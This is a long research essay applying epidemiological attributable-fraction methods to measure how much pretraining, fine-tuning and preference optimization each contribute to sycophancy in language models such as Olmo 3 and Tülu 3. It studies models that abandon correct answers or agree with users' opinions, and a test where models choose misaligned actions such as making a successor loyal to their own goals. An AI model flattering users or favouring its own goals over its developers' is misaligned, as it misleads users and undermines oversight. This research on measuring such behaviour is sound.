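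A different denominator can reverse a comparison between models. Before DPO, Tülu 3 sided against the user on 15.2 percent of opinion questions, and DPO eliminated 7.2 of those points, or 47 percent. Olmo 3 resisted bare objections 87.5 percent of the time before DPO, which eliminated 19.1 of those points, or 22 percent. Epidemiologists call this share the relative difference and use it to measure how susceptible a population is to a risk factor (Tian and Pearl 2013, *Probabilities of Causation*). Here it measures how much of the remaining resistance DPO overcame, and by that measure DPO had the larger effect on Tülu 3's opinions. The attributable fraction, which measures how much of the final sycophancy depends on DPO, is several times larger for Olmo 3's capitulation.

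### What "92 percent was already there" means

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the SFT checkpoints score at least 92 percent as high as the preference-optimized models. That percentage is R₀/R₁, or 1 minus the attributable fraction of preference optimization. The lowest of their nine ratios, 84.8/92.0, is for Tülu 3's opinions, and it falls to 83 percent if only points above the neutral score of 50 count as agreement.

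Shares attributed to different stages can add up to more than 100 percent, so we can't conclude that pretraining and SFT caused the other 92 percent. Benichou describes the same faulty inference about breast cancer, where researchers had attributed 41 percent of cases to four known risk factors. A newly discovered factor by itself could have an attributable fraction above the remaining 59 percent, because a case can require several causes together, and removing any one of them would prevent it. The 59 percent is only the share of cases that would remain without the four known factors.

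The invented model from earlier scored 30 percent after pretraining, 60 percent after SFT and 62 percent after preference optimization. The share of the final score attributable to SFT depends on what preference optimization would have done to the base model without SFT. If it would have raised the score to 62 percent anyway, SFT's share is zero. If it would have left the score at 30 percent, SFT's share is (62 − 30) / 62, or 52 percent. In both cases, SFT's share differs from the 97 percent of the final score that the model had reached after SFT.

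Several of the published ratios can't be causal shares because they exceed 100 percent, and pretraining and SFT can't have caused more than all of the sycophancy. SmolLM3's SFT checkpoint, for example, has 111 percent of the preference-optimized model's SycEval score, and the nine ratios average 101 percent. The ratios do show that these models would have been about as sycophantic on these tests without preference optimization, which is useful to a developer who hoped to solve the problem by changing that stage alone.

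Taken literally, the attributable fraction is also uninformative for pretraining. Without pretraining, the same later stages would probably not produce an assistant that could understand a user's opinion, let alone agree with it. Pretraining's fraction would therefore be close to 100 percent, as it would for writing sonnets or solving equations. Levine similarly notes that a researcher who treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could report an attributable fraction of 100 percent without learning anything about the disease. It is more informative to ask how sycophancy would change with different pretraining data.

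### Extra cases and caused cases

The calculations so far have compared totals. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) shows that an exposure may have helped cause many more cases than the difference between the totals. Its example is a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, although only 18 would have done so without the radiation. The *excess fraction*, the share of cases that are extra, is 6/24, or 25 percent.

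One possibility is that the radiation caused six leukemias and had nothing to do with the other 18. Another is that it harmed all 24 men by making every leukemia begin five years early. Without the radiation, six of the men would have fallen ill after the 20 years were over, and the other 18 would have fallen ill within the 20 years but later than they did. Greenland and Robins call the share of cases that the exposure helped to cause the *etiologic fraction*. It is 25 percent if the radiation caused only six leukemias and 100 percent if it hastened them all. Counting cases can't distinguish between these possibilities, even with a perfect comparison group, so researchers need to know how radiation causes the disease.

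Something similar can happen in training. Suppose SFT teaches a model to give in on a certain question, but DPO would have taught it to do so anyway. Skipping SFT would leave the final answer unchanged, so the question doesn't count as an extra case due to SFT, even though SFT made the model give in.

The excess fraction can also be too low when an exposure prevents some cases while causing others. Columbia University's guide *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* mentions this possibility alongside the problem of timing. It is a particular concern with training, which can easily add a behavior to some of a model's answers and remove it from others.

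On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model gives in to the user on questions 1 to 30 before DPO and on questions 16 to 45 afterward.

| Questions | Before DPO | After DPO | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | Gives in | Holds firm | 15 |
| 16–30 | Gives in | Gives in | 15 |
| 31–45 | Holds firm | Gives in | 15 |
| 46–100 | Holds firm | Holds firm | 55 |

The score is 30 percent both times, so the excess fraction is zero. But the model gives in on questions 31 to 45 only because of DPO, and those are half of the final 30 cases. The etiologic fraction is therefore at least 50 percent. It could be higher, because DPO might also have contributed to the model giving in on questions 16 to 30, for example by replacing the old cause with a new one.

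Which fraction matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether skipping DPO would make the model less sycophantic overall needs the excess fraction, which shows that it would not. A user who received bad advice on question 40 has a legitimate complaint about DPO, even though the average didn't change. Greenland and Robins raise the same issue about some proposed laws that would have compensated a plaintiff only if an exposure had more likely than not caused the disease. They show that judging this by the excess fraction is biased against the plaintiff.

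### How many cases could be new?

Even without results for individual questions, two overall scores limit how many of the final cases can be new, meaning that the model would have held firm without the stage. Tian and Pearl derive the limits. If nothing else differs between the two conditions, the share of new cases is at least (R₁ − R₀)/R₁, or zero if that is negative. It is at most

min(R₁, 1 − R₀) / R₁,

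because new cases can come only from items on which the model previously held firm, and they can't outnumber the final cases.

Applied to preference optimization, the formulas give:

| Model and test | Before | After | Attributable fraction | Largest possible share of new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, SycEval | 60.5% | 63.8% | 5% | 62% |
| Olmo 3, bare objections | 12.5% | 31.6% | 60% | 100% |
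| Olmo 3, objections that name an answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | −1% | 3% |
| Tülu 3, opinion agreement | 84.8% | 92.0% | 8% | 17% |
| SmolLM3, SycEval | 53.4% | 48.0% | −11% | 97% |

The limits are exact only if both checkpoints are tested on the same items, as in the tests by Blank and colleagues. The limits for SycEval and the opinion test are approximate.

In two rows, the totals put a fairly tight limit on how many cases can be new. Before DPO, Olmo 3 gave in to almost every objection that named an answer, so DPO can't have created more than 3 percent of the cases that remained. Likewise, at most 17 percent of Tülu 3's agreement with users can be new. The SycEval scores set a much looser limit. SmolLM3 became less sycophantic during preference optimization, but the published scores are compatible with almost all of its remaining failures being new. That extreme is unlikely, but it is quite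 plausible that some new failures replaced old ones, since Huang and Cai found that an SFT checkpoint often predicts only roughly which questions will move the finished model.

### What saved checkpoints reveal

Researchers who have both the SFT and DPO checkpoints don't need these limits, because they can ask both the same questions and count the new cases directly. The SFT checkpoint is the same model without DPO, so they can still test it on question 40. Epidemiologists can't make this comparison, because once a smoker has developed cancer, no one can examine the same person after a life without cigarettes.

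The count can be wrong if the models sample their answers at random, as deployed assistants usually do. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of giving in on each question both before and after DPO, so DPO has changed nothing. If a researcher asks each checkpoint the same 100 questions once, the later one will give in on about 30. By chance, the earlier checkpoint will not have given in on about 21 of those, so 70 percent of the cases will appear to be new.

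Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study outcomes that remain random even when all their causes are fixed. In their simplest case, the probability that a given outcome would not have occurred without the exposure is 1 − R₀, which is 0.7 here even though the exposure has no effect on the risk. For sampled answers, it is therefore safer to estimate the probability of giving in on each question at both checkpoints and compare the two. Researchers can also ask the same checkpoint each question twice to see how many answers change by chance alone. Yang and colleagues (on SycEval) and Blank and colleagues avoided this randomness by always having the model choose its most probable next token, but a tiny change in a nearly even choice can then reverse an answer.

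A saved checkpoint shows only what the model would have been like without any of the training that came after it. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 shows the model with neither DPO nor the RLVR stage that followed, but it can't show what the released model would have been like if the developers had skipped DPO and kept RLVR. To find R₀ for SFT alone, researchers would need a model that skipped SFT but went through the same DPO and RLVR. Saving a copy after every stage doesn't produce such a model.

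## Why can the shares of several stages add up to more than 100 percent?

Even if developers trained the missing models and researchers could calculate the attributable fraction of every stage, the fractions might add up to more than 100 percent, as they do for some diseases. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates of the share of the world's esophageal cancer deaths that are due to smoking (39.1 percent), alcohol (31.8), a diet low in fruit (19.0), high body mass index (18.6) and chewing tobacco (7.3). These add up to 115.8 percent, and the list doesn't include every cause of the disease. All five estimates can still be right, because one death can count toward several causes.

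### Cases that need two causes

The usual explanation is a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduce it with a light switch. The lamp lights only if the switch is on, the bulb works, the wiring is sound and the building has power. Together these conditions form a *sufficient cause*, a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome. Each condition is a *component cause*. Because the set is minimal, removing any component prevents the outcome, unless another sufficient cause is also complete.

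Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, apply the model to a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who smoke and have also worked with asbestos. Of these people, 35 develop lung cancer. Only 1 would have done so without either exposure, 10 with smoking alone and 5 with asbestos alone. Assume that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, and that nobody's cancer could have been caused by smoking without asbestos and equally by asbestos without smoking. The cases then divide as follows:

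| What the cancer required | Cases | Prevented by removing smoking | Prevented by removing asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking only | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Asbestos only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both exposures | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 35 | 30 (86%) | 25 (71%) |

(The manuscript's figure of 61 percent for asbestos is an arithmetic error.) The two shares add up to 157 percent, but removing both exposures would prevent only 34 of the 35 cases, or 97 percent. The sum is 60 points higher because both shares include the 21 cases that needed both exposures, which are 60 percent of the total.

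The exposures can act at different times. Pearce and Greenland imagine someone who smokes at 18 to 20 and works with asbestos at 45 to 65. Training stages can combine in the same way, even though one ends before the next begins. Suppose a model abandons a correct answer only because its SFT data taught it to apologize when challenged and its preference data taught it to follow an apology with a new answer. With neutral data in either stage, it would have kept its answer. The abandoned answer therefore counts fully toward the shares of both SFT and preference optimization.

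A case with ten component causes could count ten times, once toward each cause's share, so Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of the shares has no upper limit. Their example is phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can cause intellectual disability. A suitable diet prevents the disability, although many people consider the condition purely genetic. The disability is therefore 100 percent attributable to genes and also 100 percent attributable to diet.

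Shares can also add up to less than 100 percent. If either of two causes would be enough to produce a case, removing just one of them changes nothing. Each then has an attributable fraction of zero, although removing both would prevent the case.

### Interaction on two scales

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Whether this is so can depend on how a researcher measures the effect. Let p₀₀ be the risk without either cause, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the risks with only one of them, and p₁₁ the risk with both. In *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), VanderWeele and Knol define interaction on the additive scale as

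p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀,

which is zero when the effect of both causes together equals the sum of their separate effects. On the multiplicative scale, the measure is

(p₁₁ · p₀₀) / (p₁₀ · p₀₁),

which is 1 when each cause multiplies the risk by the same factor whether or not the other is present.

| Example | Neither | First cause only | Second cause only | Both | Additive interaction | Multiplicative interaction |
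|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and smoking, invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | +6 | 1.00 |
| Two unnamed causes, invented risks in percent | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Asbestos and smoking, measured risks of lung cancer in percent | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 4.50 | +2.99 | 0.78 |

The first row, Rothman and Greenland's head and neck cancer example, shows an interaction only on the additive scale. The second row shows one only on the multiplicative scale. In the third row, the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects but smaller than their product. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two causes both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that two training stages "interact" therefore tells the reader almost nothing unless the writer names a scale. In the two-response calculation for preference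 optimization, for example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor at any starting rate, but the increase in percentage points varies widely with that rate.

The additive scale is the one that determines whether shares overlap, because shares are counts of cases. Adding the two separate attributable fractions and subtracting the fraction for removing both causes gives

(p₁₁ − p₀₁)/p₁₁ + (p₁₁ − p₁₀)/p₁₁ − (p₁₁ − p₀₀)/p₁₁ = (p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀)/p₁₁.

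The right side is the additive interaction as a share of all cases. In the first row, among people who both smoke and drink, 75 percent of cases are attributable to smoking, 67 percent to alcohol and 92 percent to the two together. The overlap is 50 percent, or 6/12.

Two fractions therefore add up to more than 100 percent exactly when p₁₁ is greater than p₁₀ + p₀₁. VanderWeele and Knol show that, if nothing else distorts the comparison, this inequality proves that some people would fall ill with both causes but not with either one alone. Without such people, everyone who fell ill with both causes would also have fallen ill with at least one of them alone, so p₁₁ could not exceed p₁₀ + p₀₁. A total above 100 percent therefore means that some cases need both causes.

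Olmo 3's preference data provide a real example of shares that add up to too little. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, capitulation was 12.5 percent before DPO, 21.1 with only the GPT-judged pairs, 38.1 with only the Qwen pairs and 31.6 with both. The additive interaction is

31.6 − 21.1 − 38.1 + 12.5 = −15.1 points.

Removing the Qwen pairs would prevent a third of the official model's capitulation, but removing the GPT-judged pairs would increase it by a fifth. These effects sum to a reduction of only about an eighth, although removing both sources would eliminate 60 percent of the capitulation. Part of the shortfall might come from less training, because each separate run used only about half as many pairs.

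Two causes can interact in the rates even if neither changes how the other works. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops only if two independent steps both occur. Each step normally has a probability of 1 percent. One exposure raises only the probability of the first step, to 2 percent, and another raises only that of the second, to 5 percent. The risk of disease is 0.01 percent with neither exposure, 0.02 or 0.05 percent with one, and 0.10 percent with both. The attributable fractions are therefore 50 and 80 percent, which add up to 130 percent.

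To tailor its answers to a user's political views, a model has to infer those views and then favor the matching answer. Pretraining might improve the inference, while preference optimization strengthens the tendency to agree. Their shares would then overlap because tailoring depends on both steps, even if preference optimization changed every model in the same way.

### The same reinforcement learning on different pretraining data

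The clearest experimental evidence that training stages can interact comes from models trained on mathematics. For *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues pretrained small language models from scratch, which let them choose the data. They combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of solved problems in recognizably different styles. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are computer programs with different conventions, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose.

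The researchers then applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained models, using grade-school math problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, whatever the style of the solution. Nearly every model soon wrote almost all of its solutions in a single style, but which style it was depended on the pretraining data.

Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model with 150 million parameters on a mix containing TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style. Within one pass through the reinforcement learning problems, it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM style. They then pretrained another model with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four. It started with a similar mixture of styles, and its TinyGSM solutions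 were more accurate, but the same reinforcement learning moved it almost entirely to the OpenMathInstruct1 style, which lowered its overall accuracy.

Reinforcement learning greatly increased the TinyGSM style in one model and nearly eliminated it in the other. VanderWeele and Knol call such a reversal a qualitative interaction. The reversal doesn't depend on whether effects are measured on an additive or a multiplicative scale, because switching scales can't turn an increase into a decrease. It would also have been hard to predict from the models' initial outputs, which were similar.

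Model size mattered too. Two models were pretrained on the same three datasets. During reinforcement learning, the one with 150 million parameters settled on the TinyGSM style, while the one with a billion settled on prose, which had previously been its least common style.

Reinforcement learning raised the first model's use of TinyGSM style from 28 percent to nearly 100 percent, so the attributable fraction for reinforcement learning is about 70 percent. A model never trained on TinyGSM would hardly have written in that style, so the attributable fraction for the TinyGSM data in pretraining must be close to 100 percent. The two fractions add up to about 170 percent.

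Rothman and Greenland discuss a similar case in poultry. Chickens develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one of them and considers it genetic. Another farmer, who owns only that breed and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, considers it a result of diet. Each farmer attributes the trait to the factor that varies on their own farm.

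Research on training carries the same risk. Blank and colleagues kept the starting model fixed and found that changing the preference data made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues found the same for pretraining data when they kept the reinforcement learning fixed. The two results are compatible. Their paper, *Echo Chamber*, is about the style of mathematical solutions in very small models, so it doesn't establish how strongly the stages interact in producing sycophancy. But it shows that the effect of a later stage can reverse when only the pretraining data change.

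### Dividing the total among three sources

If shares overlap, anyone who wants them to add up to 100 percent needs a rule for dividing the cases that several causes produced together. The following example is invented. Let P, F and D stand for data that promote sycophancy in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. The developers can replace any of them with neutral data. They train eight models, all of which go through the three stages in the usual order, and measure how often each finished model gives in to users:

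| Sycophancy-promoting data | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| P | 10% |
| F | 10% |
| D | 5% |
| P and F | 25% |
| P and D | 20% |
| F and D | 20% |
| P, F and D | 50% |

In the model with all three, replacing P lowers the rate from 50 to 20 percent, so P's attributable fraction is 60 percent. F's fraction is also 60 percent, and D's is 50 percent. The three fractions add up to 170 percent.

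One way to avoid counting cases twice is to remove the causes one after another. The statisticians Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced *sequential attributable fractions* to do this in 1995. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes one of their examples, in which smoking accounted for 41.2 percent of chronic cough, and smoking and occupational dust together for 51.2 percent. If smoking is removed first, the sequential fraction for dust is the difference, 10.0 percent.

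Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, give a causal definition. Let R be the actual rate and R(S) the rate if the causes in the set S had never been present. The sequential fraction for a further cause j is

[R(S) − R(S and j)] / R.

These fractions add up to the joint fraction for all the causes, whatever the order of removal. In the invented example, the joint fraction is (50 − 5)/50, or 90 percent. The remaining 10 percent is sycophancy that occurs without any of the three causes.

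Ferguson and colleagues stress that removing one cause can change another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. The same could happen in training. If the SFT model writes some of the responses that later become preference data, replacing the SFT data with neutral data would change the preference data too. The developers would then have to decide whether "removing F" includes this indirect effect, which the invented rates leave out.

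The shares depend heavily on the order in which the developers add or remove the sources. Adding them in training order raises the rate from 5 to 10 percent with P, to 25 percent with F and to 50 percent with D. These increases are 10, 30 and 50 percent of the final rate. Removing the sources in reverse order gives the same shares, but removing P first, then F and then D gives 60, 30 and 0 percent.

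*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* favors ordering causes by their place in a causal sequence, which here would suggest training order. Each share is then the amount its source added to the effect of the earlier ones, which is a sensible thing to measure. The shares resemble the differences between checkpoints, except that a checkpoint has had no later training, while these models have had later training on neutral data. But when an earlier and a later source produce sycophancy only in combination, the later one gets all the blame.

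Eide and Gefeller's alternative is the *average attributable fraction*, which averages a cause's sequential fractions over every possible order of removal. With three sources there are six orders. The table gives the number of percentage points by which each removal lowers the rate:

| Order of removal | P | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, F, D | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| P, D, F | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| F, P, D | 15 | 30 | 0 |
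| F, D, P | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| D, P, F | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| D, F, P | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 11.7 |

Dividing the averages by the final rate of 50 percent gives shares of 33.3 percent each for P and F, 23.3 percent for D and 10 percent for the background. The six orders are the orders in which influences are removed, not the order of training, so no model in the example learns from preference data before pretraining.

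An analyst can also give interactions their own shares. VanderWeele and Knol attribute 51.4 percent of the joint effect of smoking and a genetic variant on lung cancer to smoking alone, 0.8 percent to the variant alone and 47.8 percent to their interaction. In the invented example, P and F each add 5 points alone, and D adds none. Each pair of sources adds another 10 points beyond the separate effects, and all three together add a further 5. With the background rate of 5, these pieces add up to the final 50 percent.

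Removing one source at a time counts an interaction fully toward every source involved. Adding the sources in training order counts it only toward the latest of them, and averaging over all possible orders divides it equally among them.

| Rule | P | F | D | Interactions | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 60% | 60% | 50% | – | – | 170% |
| Add in training order | 10% | 30% | 50% | – | 10% | 100% |
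| Average over all orders | 33.3% | 33.3% | 23.3% | – | 10% | 100% |
| Count interactions separately | 10% | 10% | 0% | 70% | 10% | 100% |

All four rules use the same eight rates, but the preference data are the largest source under one rule and the smallest under the other three. Two researchers who choose different rules could therefore agree about every measurement and still disagree about which stage deserves most of the blame.

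### What averaging settles

The average attributable fraction applies the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. As *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* defines it, each player receives the average of what that player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. *A Balanced Multimodal Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Robust Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

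- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if two payoffs are added together, each player's share of the sum is the sum of that player's shares.

The last condition is convenient for a test with several subjects. If SycEval gave equal weight to mathematics and medicine, a stage's points on the whole test would be the average of its points on the two subjects. The dummy condition doesn't apply to D in the example, because D adds sycophancy whenever P or F is present.

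If one accepts these conditions, averaging determines how to divide the total. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (Erren and Morfeld, 2011) recommends it for cases in which several exposures share responsibility. Separate teams that ran the stages could also use it to split the cost of correcting a sycophantic model. However, dividing interactions equally is a convention about fairness, which the developers could not discover by studying the model.

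In particular, averaging can't show how the causes work. Pearce and Greenland describe a group of two people in which either exposure alone makes one person ill and both exposures together make both people ill. Each exposure might harm a different person, or one person might fall ill from either exposure and the other only from both together. The rates are the same in both situations, so averaging assigns each exposure half of the illness either way. Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, make the related point that average attributable fractions don't represent the proportion of cases that an exposure caused.

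The average shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose F consists of two datasets that promote sycophancy only when the developers use both. Counting them as separate causes raises their combined share from 33.3 to 41.7 percent and lowers P's share to 29.2 percent and D's to 19.2 percent, even though the eight models stay the same. Developers face this choice when they decide whether mid-training is part of pretraining or a separate stage.

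An average share also does not predict the effect of replacing a source. Averaging assigns D 11.7 points of sycophancy, but replacing only D would lower the rate by 25 points, and replacing D after P and F have already been replaced would not lower it at all. A developer who can change only one dataset would do better to compare the results of replacing one source at a time, even though the shares calculated that way add up to 170 percent.

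Some methods produce shares that add up because they leave out interactions between stages. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage as the difference between the finished model and one that skipped the stage. To avoid retraining, they estimate this effect from a record of the original training run. They approximate how a small change at each training step would have affected the finished model, then sum the results over the stage's steps. The estimate for several stages together is therefore always the sum of their separate estimates. If such a method got the separate effects of P, F and D exactly right, at 30, 30 and 25 points, it would put their joint effect at 85 points, although the whole rate is only 50.

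Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining on photographs of faces, online comments and chest X-rays. When they skipped one stage at a time, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.98. These results support using the method to find influential stages, but they don't establish that the effects of separate stages add up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be inadequate when higher-order effects, which include interactions, are large. They also prove a limit on the error, but it grows exponentially with the number of training steps after a stage begins, so the guarantee is weakest for pretraining. To measure how two stages interact, researchers still have to train models with each stage changed separately and with both changed together.

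## How can the effect of one stage be isolated by experiment?

To measure the effect of one stage, researchers need a second model for comparison, and they have to decide what training it gets in place of that stage. For pretraining, they can pretrain two models on different data and give both the same later training, since a model with no pretraining couldn't hold a conversation. The comparison measures the effect of one version of pretraining relative to another. The same approach suits supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, because developers more often choose between two datasets than decide whether to use one at all.

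### Pretraining on different data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told that it is one. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and mid-trained on another 50 billion. The first model was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

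Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The questions cover sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and other topics, but the score combines them all. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents dealt with situations like those in the first set of questions, but not those in the second.

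| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The share of the first model's misaligned choices that we attribute to its pretraining data depends on what we imagine replacing that data with. For the first set of questions, the share is (45 − 31)/45, or 31 percent, if the replacement is text without AI. It is (45 − 9)/45, or 80 percent, if the replacement is the same text with documents about aligned AI.

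Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using a recipe close to Olmo 3's. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose pretraining data included text about aligned AI. This is good evidence that pretraining data can affect a finished assistant's choices, although the test doesn't show how large the effect would be for sycophancy alone.

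The documents about misaligned AI made the base model choose the misaligned action somewhat more often, but after identical later training, the model pretrained on them chose it *less* often than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. If so, the effect of these documents changes direction depending on whether later training follows, much as the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematical style depended on the pretraining mix. But the researchers trained each model only once, and their error bars reflect only differences in prompt wording. The initial 6-point increase also didn't appear on the second set of questions. The reversal could therefore be due to chance, though a gap of 25 points probably isn't.

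### Leakage between stages

Replacing the data of one stage isolates that stage's effect only if the data don't carry the effects of another stage, and in recent models they often do. Web text collected since the release of ChatGPT contains many conversations with AI assistants, so a base model can learn how a preference-optimized assistant talks before its own developers have done any preference optimization. Mid-training mixes also include exemplary replies, and Gupta and colleagues mention that instruct models wrote some of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. The responses used in supervised fine-tuning often come directly from other companies' finished assistants.

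Suppose that RLHF made an early assistant sycophantic, and that the developers of a later model used the assistant's replies for supervised fine-tuning. The later model learns to be sycophantic by imitation. Its own preference optimization then changes little, because the model already agrees with users about as much as the reward favors. A checkpoint study would correctly find that the behavior appeared during supervised fine-tuning, but it might never have appeared without the earlier model's RLHF. Whether preference optimization caused the behavior can therefore have different answers for the model's own training and for the whole history of its data, and researchers can use checkpoints to answer only for the model's own training.

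Yang and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether text written by assistants carries sycophancy. They scored a public dataset of human preferences along their sycophancy direction. It scored below both the SFT data and the preference data in all three model families, as we would expect if assistant-written text carries the trait. However, the people's comments in the dataset also differ from an assistant's replies in tone, length and subject, and any of these could affect the score.

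Filtering out sycophantic examples wouldn't solve the problem either, because Olmo 3's DPO data increase capitulation even though they contain almost none. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a language model to search the data for sycophantic replies, and it flagged less than 1 percent of them.

A better approach is to control which model generates the data. Olmo 3's DPO checkpoint capitulates more often than its SFT checkpoint. Researchers could have both checkpoints answer the same prompts, then fine-tune one copy of a base model on each set of answers. Any difference in sycophancy between the two copies would be an effect of Olmo 3's preference optimization, passed to another model through that model's SFT data.

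Leakage can also make a real cause look harmless. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's base model solves more mathematics problems when given the word "Okay" as a cue. That word opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in the mid-training data. When the researchers changed the opening word and repeated mid-training, "Okay" still helped, as it had before mid-training. An experimenter who looked only at mid-training might have concluded that its data had nothing to do with the cue's effect, but the effect may have had two sources, either of which was enough. The same could happen with sycophancy if a developer removes sycophantic conversations from the SFT data but leaves thousands of similar ones in the pretraining corpus.

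### Swapping the instruction data

Swapping the fine-tuning data of existing base models takes much less compute than pretraining new ones. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. They combined two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations. Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks, and they cut it from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, making 12 models. To save compute, they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

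The test for each bias compares a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. For anchoring, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of some equipment to devote to a project. One version first asks whether the share should be more than 74 percent, a number that ought to be irrelevant. The score runs from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model's answers shift in the direction typical of people and zero means no systematic shift.

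Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and asked whether the points group better by base model or by instruction dataset. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its own group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. The silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

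averaged over all the models. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping means nothing. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The researchers concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction data make only minor adjustments.

A silhouette of 0.104 is higher than 0.028, but both are low. Two models with the same base were on average only 11 percent closer together than two with different bases. The paper's appendix gives the scores of all 12 models, which makes a more detailed breakdown possible. Write m₁₁ and m₁₂ for the average scores of OLMo with Tulu-2 and with Flan, and m₂₁ and m₂₂ for those of T5. For each bias, the base model accounts for

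12 · [(m₁₁ + m₁₂ − m₂₁ − m₂₂)/4]²

of the total squared variation among the 12 scores. The formula for the dataset compares m₁₁ + m₂₁ with m₁₂ + m₂₂ instead, and the one for their interaction compares m₁₁ + m₂₂ with m₁₂ + m₂₁. The rest is variation between seeds. Adding up the results for all 32 biases gives:

| Source of variation | Share of the total | After subtracting what chance would produce |
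|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 13% |
| Instruction dataset | 13% | 6% |
| Interaction of the two | 11% | 4% |
| Random seed | 56% | – |

The base model is the largest systematic source of variation, accounting for about twice as much as the instruction data. But it accounts for only slightly more than the instruction data and the interaction combined, and all three effects are small compared with the differences between runs that varied only in random seed. For example, OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53 for status quo bias with one seed, −0.44 with the second and +0.27 with the third. Most studies of sycophancy across training stages rely on a single run of each stage.

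The overall shares also hide large differences between the biases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect (the wording of a choice changes the answer) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion (losses count for more than equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias (seeking information that can't affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

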